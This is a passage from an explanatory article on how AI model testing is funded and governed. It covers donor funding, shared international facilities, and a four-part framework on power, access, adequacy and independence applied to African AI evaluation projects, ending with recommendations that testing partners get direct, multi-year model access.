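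Donations can arrive quickly and pay for things that federal rules make difficult. But donors can change their minds, and both IFP and the Federation of American Scientists see a foundation as a supplement to public funding. An AI company might also donate and so fund a fellow who tests its models. The foundation could refuse money from developers, as METR refuses fees, but it would then lose some of its richest potential donors.

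### Sharing the cost between countries

Most countries could not justify an $84 million testing centre of their own. Members of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, solved a similar problem by sharing one facility. Together they pay over a billion Swiss francs a year, roughly in proportion to national income. A joint AI testing facility could be far cheaper than CERN and would spare each country the cost of building the same tasks and secure computers. However, developers would have to trust every member with access to their models. The White House's attempt to delay AISI's testing suggests this would be difficult.

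The closest existing arrangement is the three joint testing exercises run by the international network of AI institutes, which had ten members. The countries that led each exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Australia ran its own tests in two exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office did so in one. Adan and colleagues found no record that Canada or Kenya ran a model in any of them. Poverty can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich, and either country may have chosen its role.

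### Who controls the compute and the access

Adan and colleagues developed a framework for such cases, with four questions:

- **Power:** who decides what to test and how, and who controls the computing, data, money and model access?
- **Access:** on what terms can the evaluator use these resources, and for how long?
- **Adequacy:** are the tests rigorous, and do they suit the place where people will use the AI?
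- **Independence:** can the evaluator choose its targets, publish its findings and continue without anyone's permission?

They applied it to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. The table shows eight of them. It leaves out two in which no African researcher had a role in design or analysis, and two that reviewed existing evidence without running any models.

| Project | Who designed the tests | Who controlled the resources | Independence of the African participants |
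|---|---|---|---|
| Joint multilingual test | Others | Others | None |
| Kenya in the joint test of agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African teams | Others | Partial |
| Lelapa AI's InkubaLM (a language model) | African team | Shared | Partial |
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) and SAfriSenti (sentiment analysis) | African teams | African teams | High |

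Teams that controlled only the design of their tests were at most partly independent, in part because Adan and colleagues define independence to include being able to run and repeat tests. This pattern comes from only 12 projects, too few for a statistical finding, but the cases show how teams become dependent. IrokoBench relied on five separate short-term sources of computing, and Uhura tested OpenAI's models with free credits from OpenAI. A provider can end such support before the team has tested the next version.

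More hardware would not always have helped. A study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries, one of the projects without African researchers in a leading role, ran on a single consumer graphics card in Barcelona. Sunbird AI used only about 20 hours of accelerator time for its main study, which a foundation grant paid for. However, Sunbird was working on speech recognition and wasn't testing a large closed model, which would have required a company's permission.

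The US centre, like Uhura, designs its own tests but depends on developers for access to models. A larger budget would not change that dependence. The FRONTIER Act would give auditors a legal right of access, but the companies they audit would pay them.

Adan and colleagues recommend that partners in joint tests receive model access directly, under written multi-year terms. Each partner should lead part of the work, including its scoring, and be free to publish separately and reuse the tools. This would cost far less than a new laboratory and could improve the results. In the joint test of agents, automatic grading was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's researchers were well placed to notice the mistakes in Kiswahili, but they did not control the grader.
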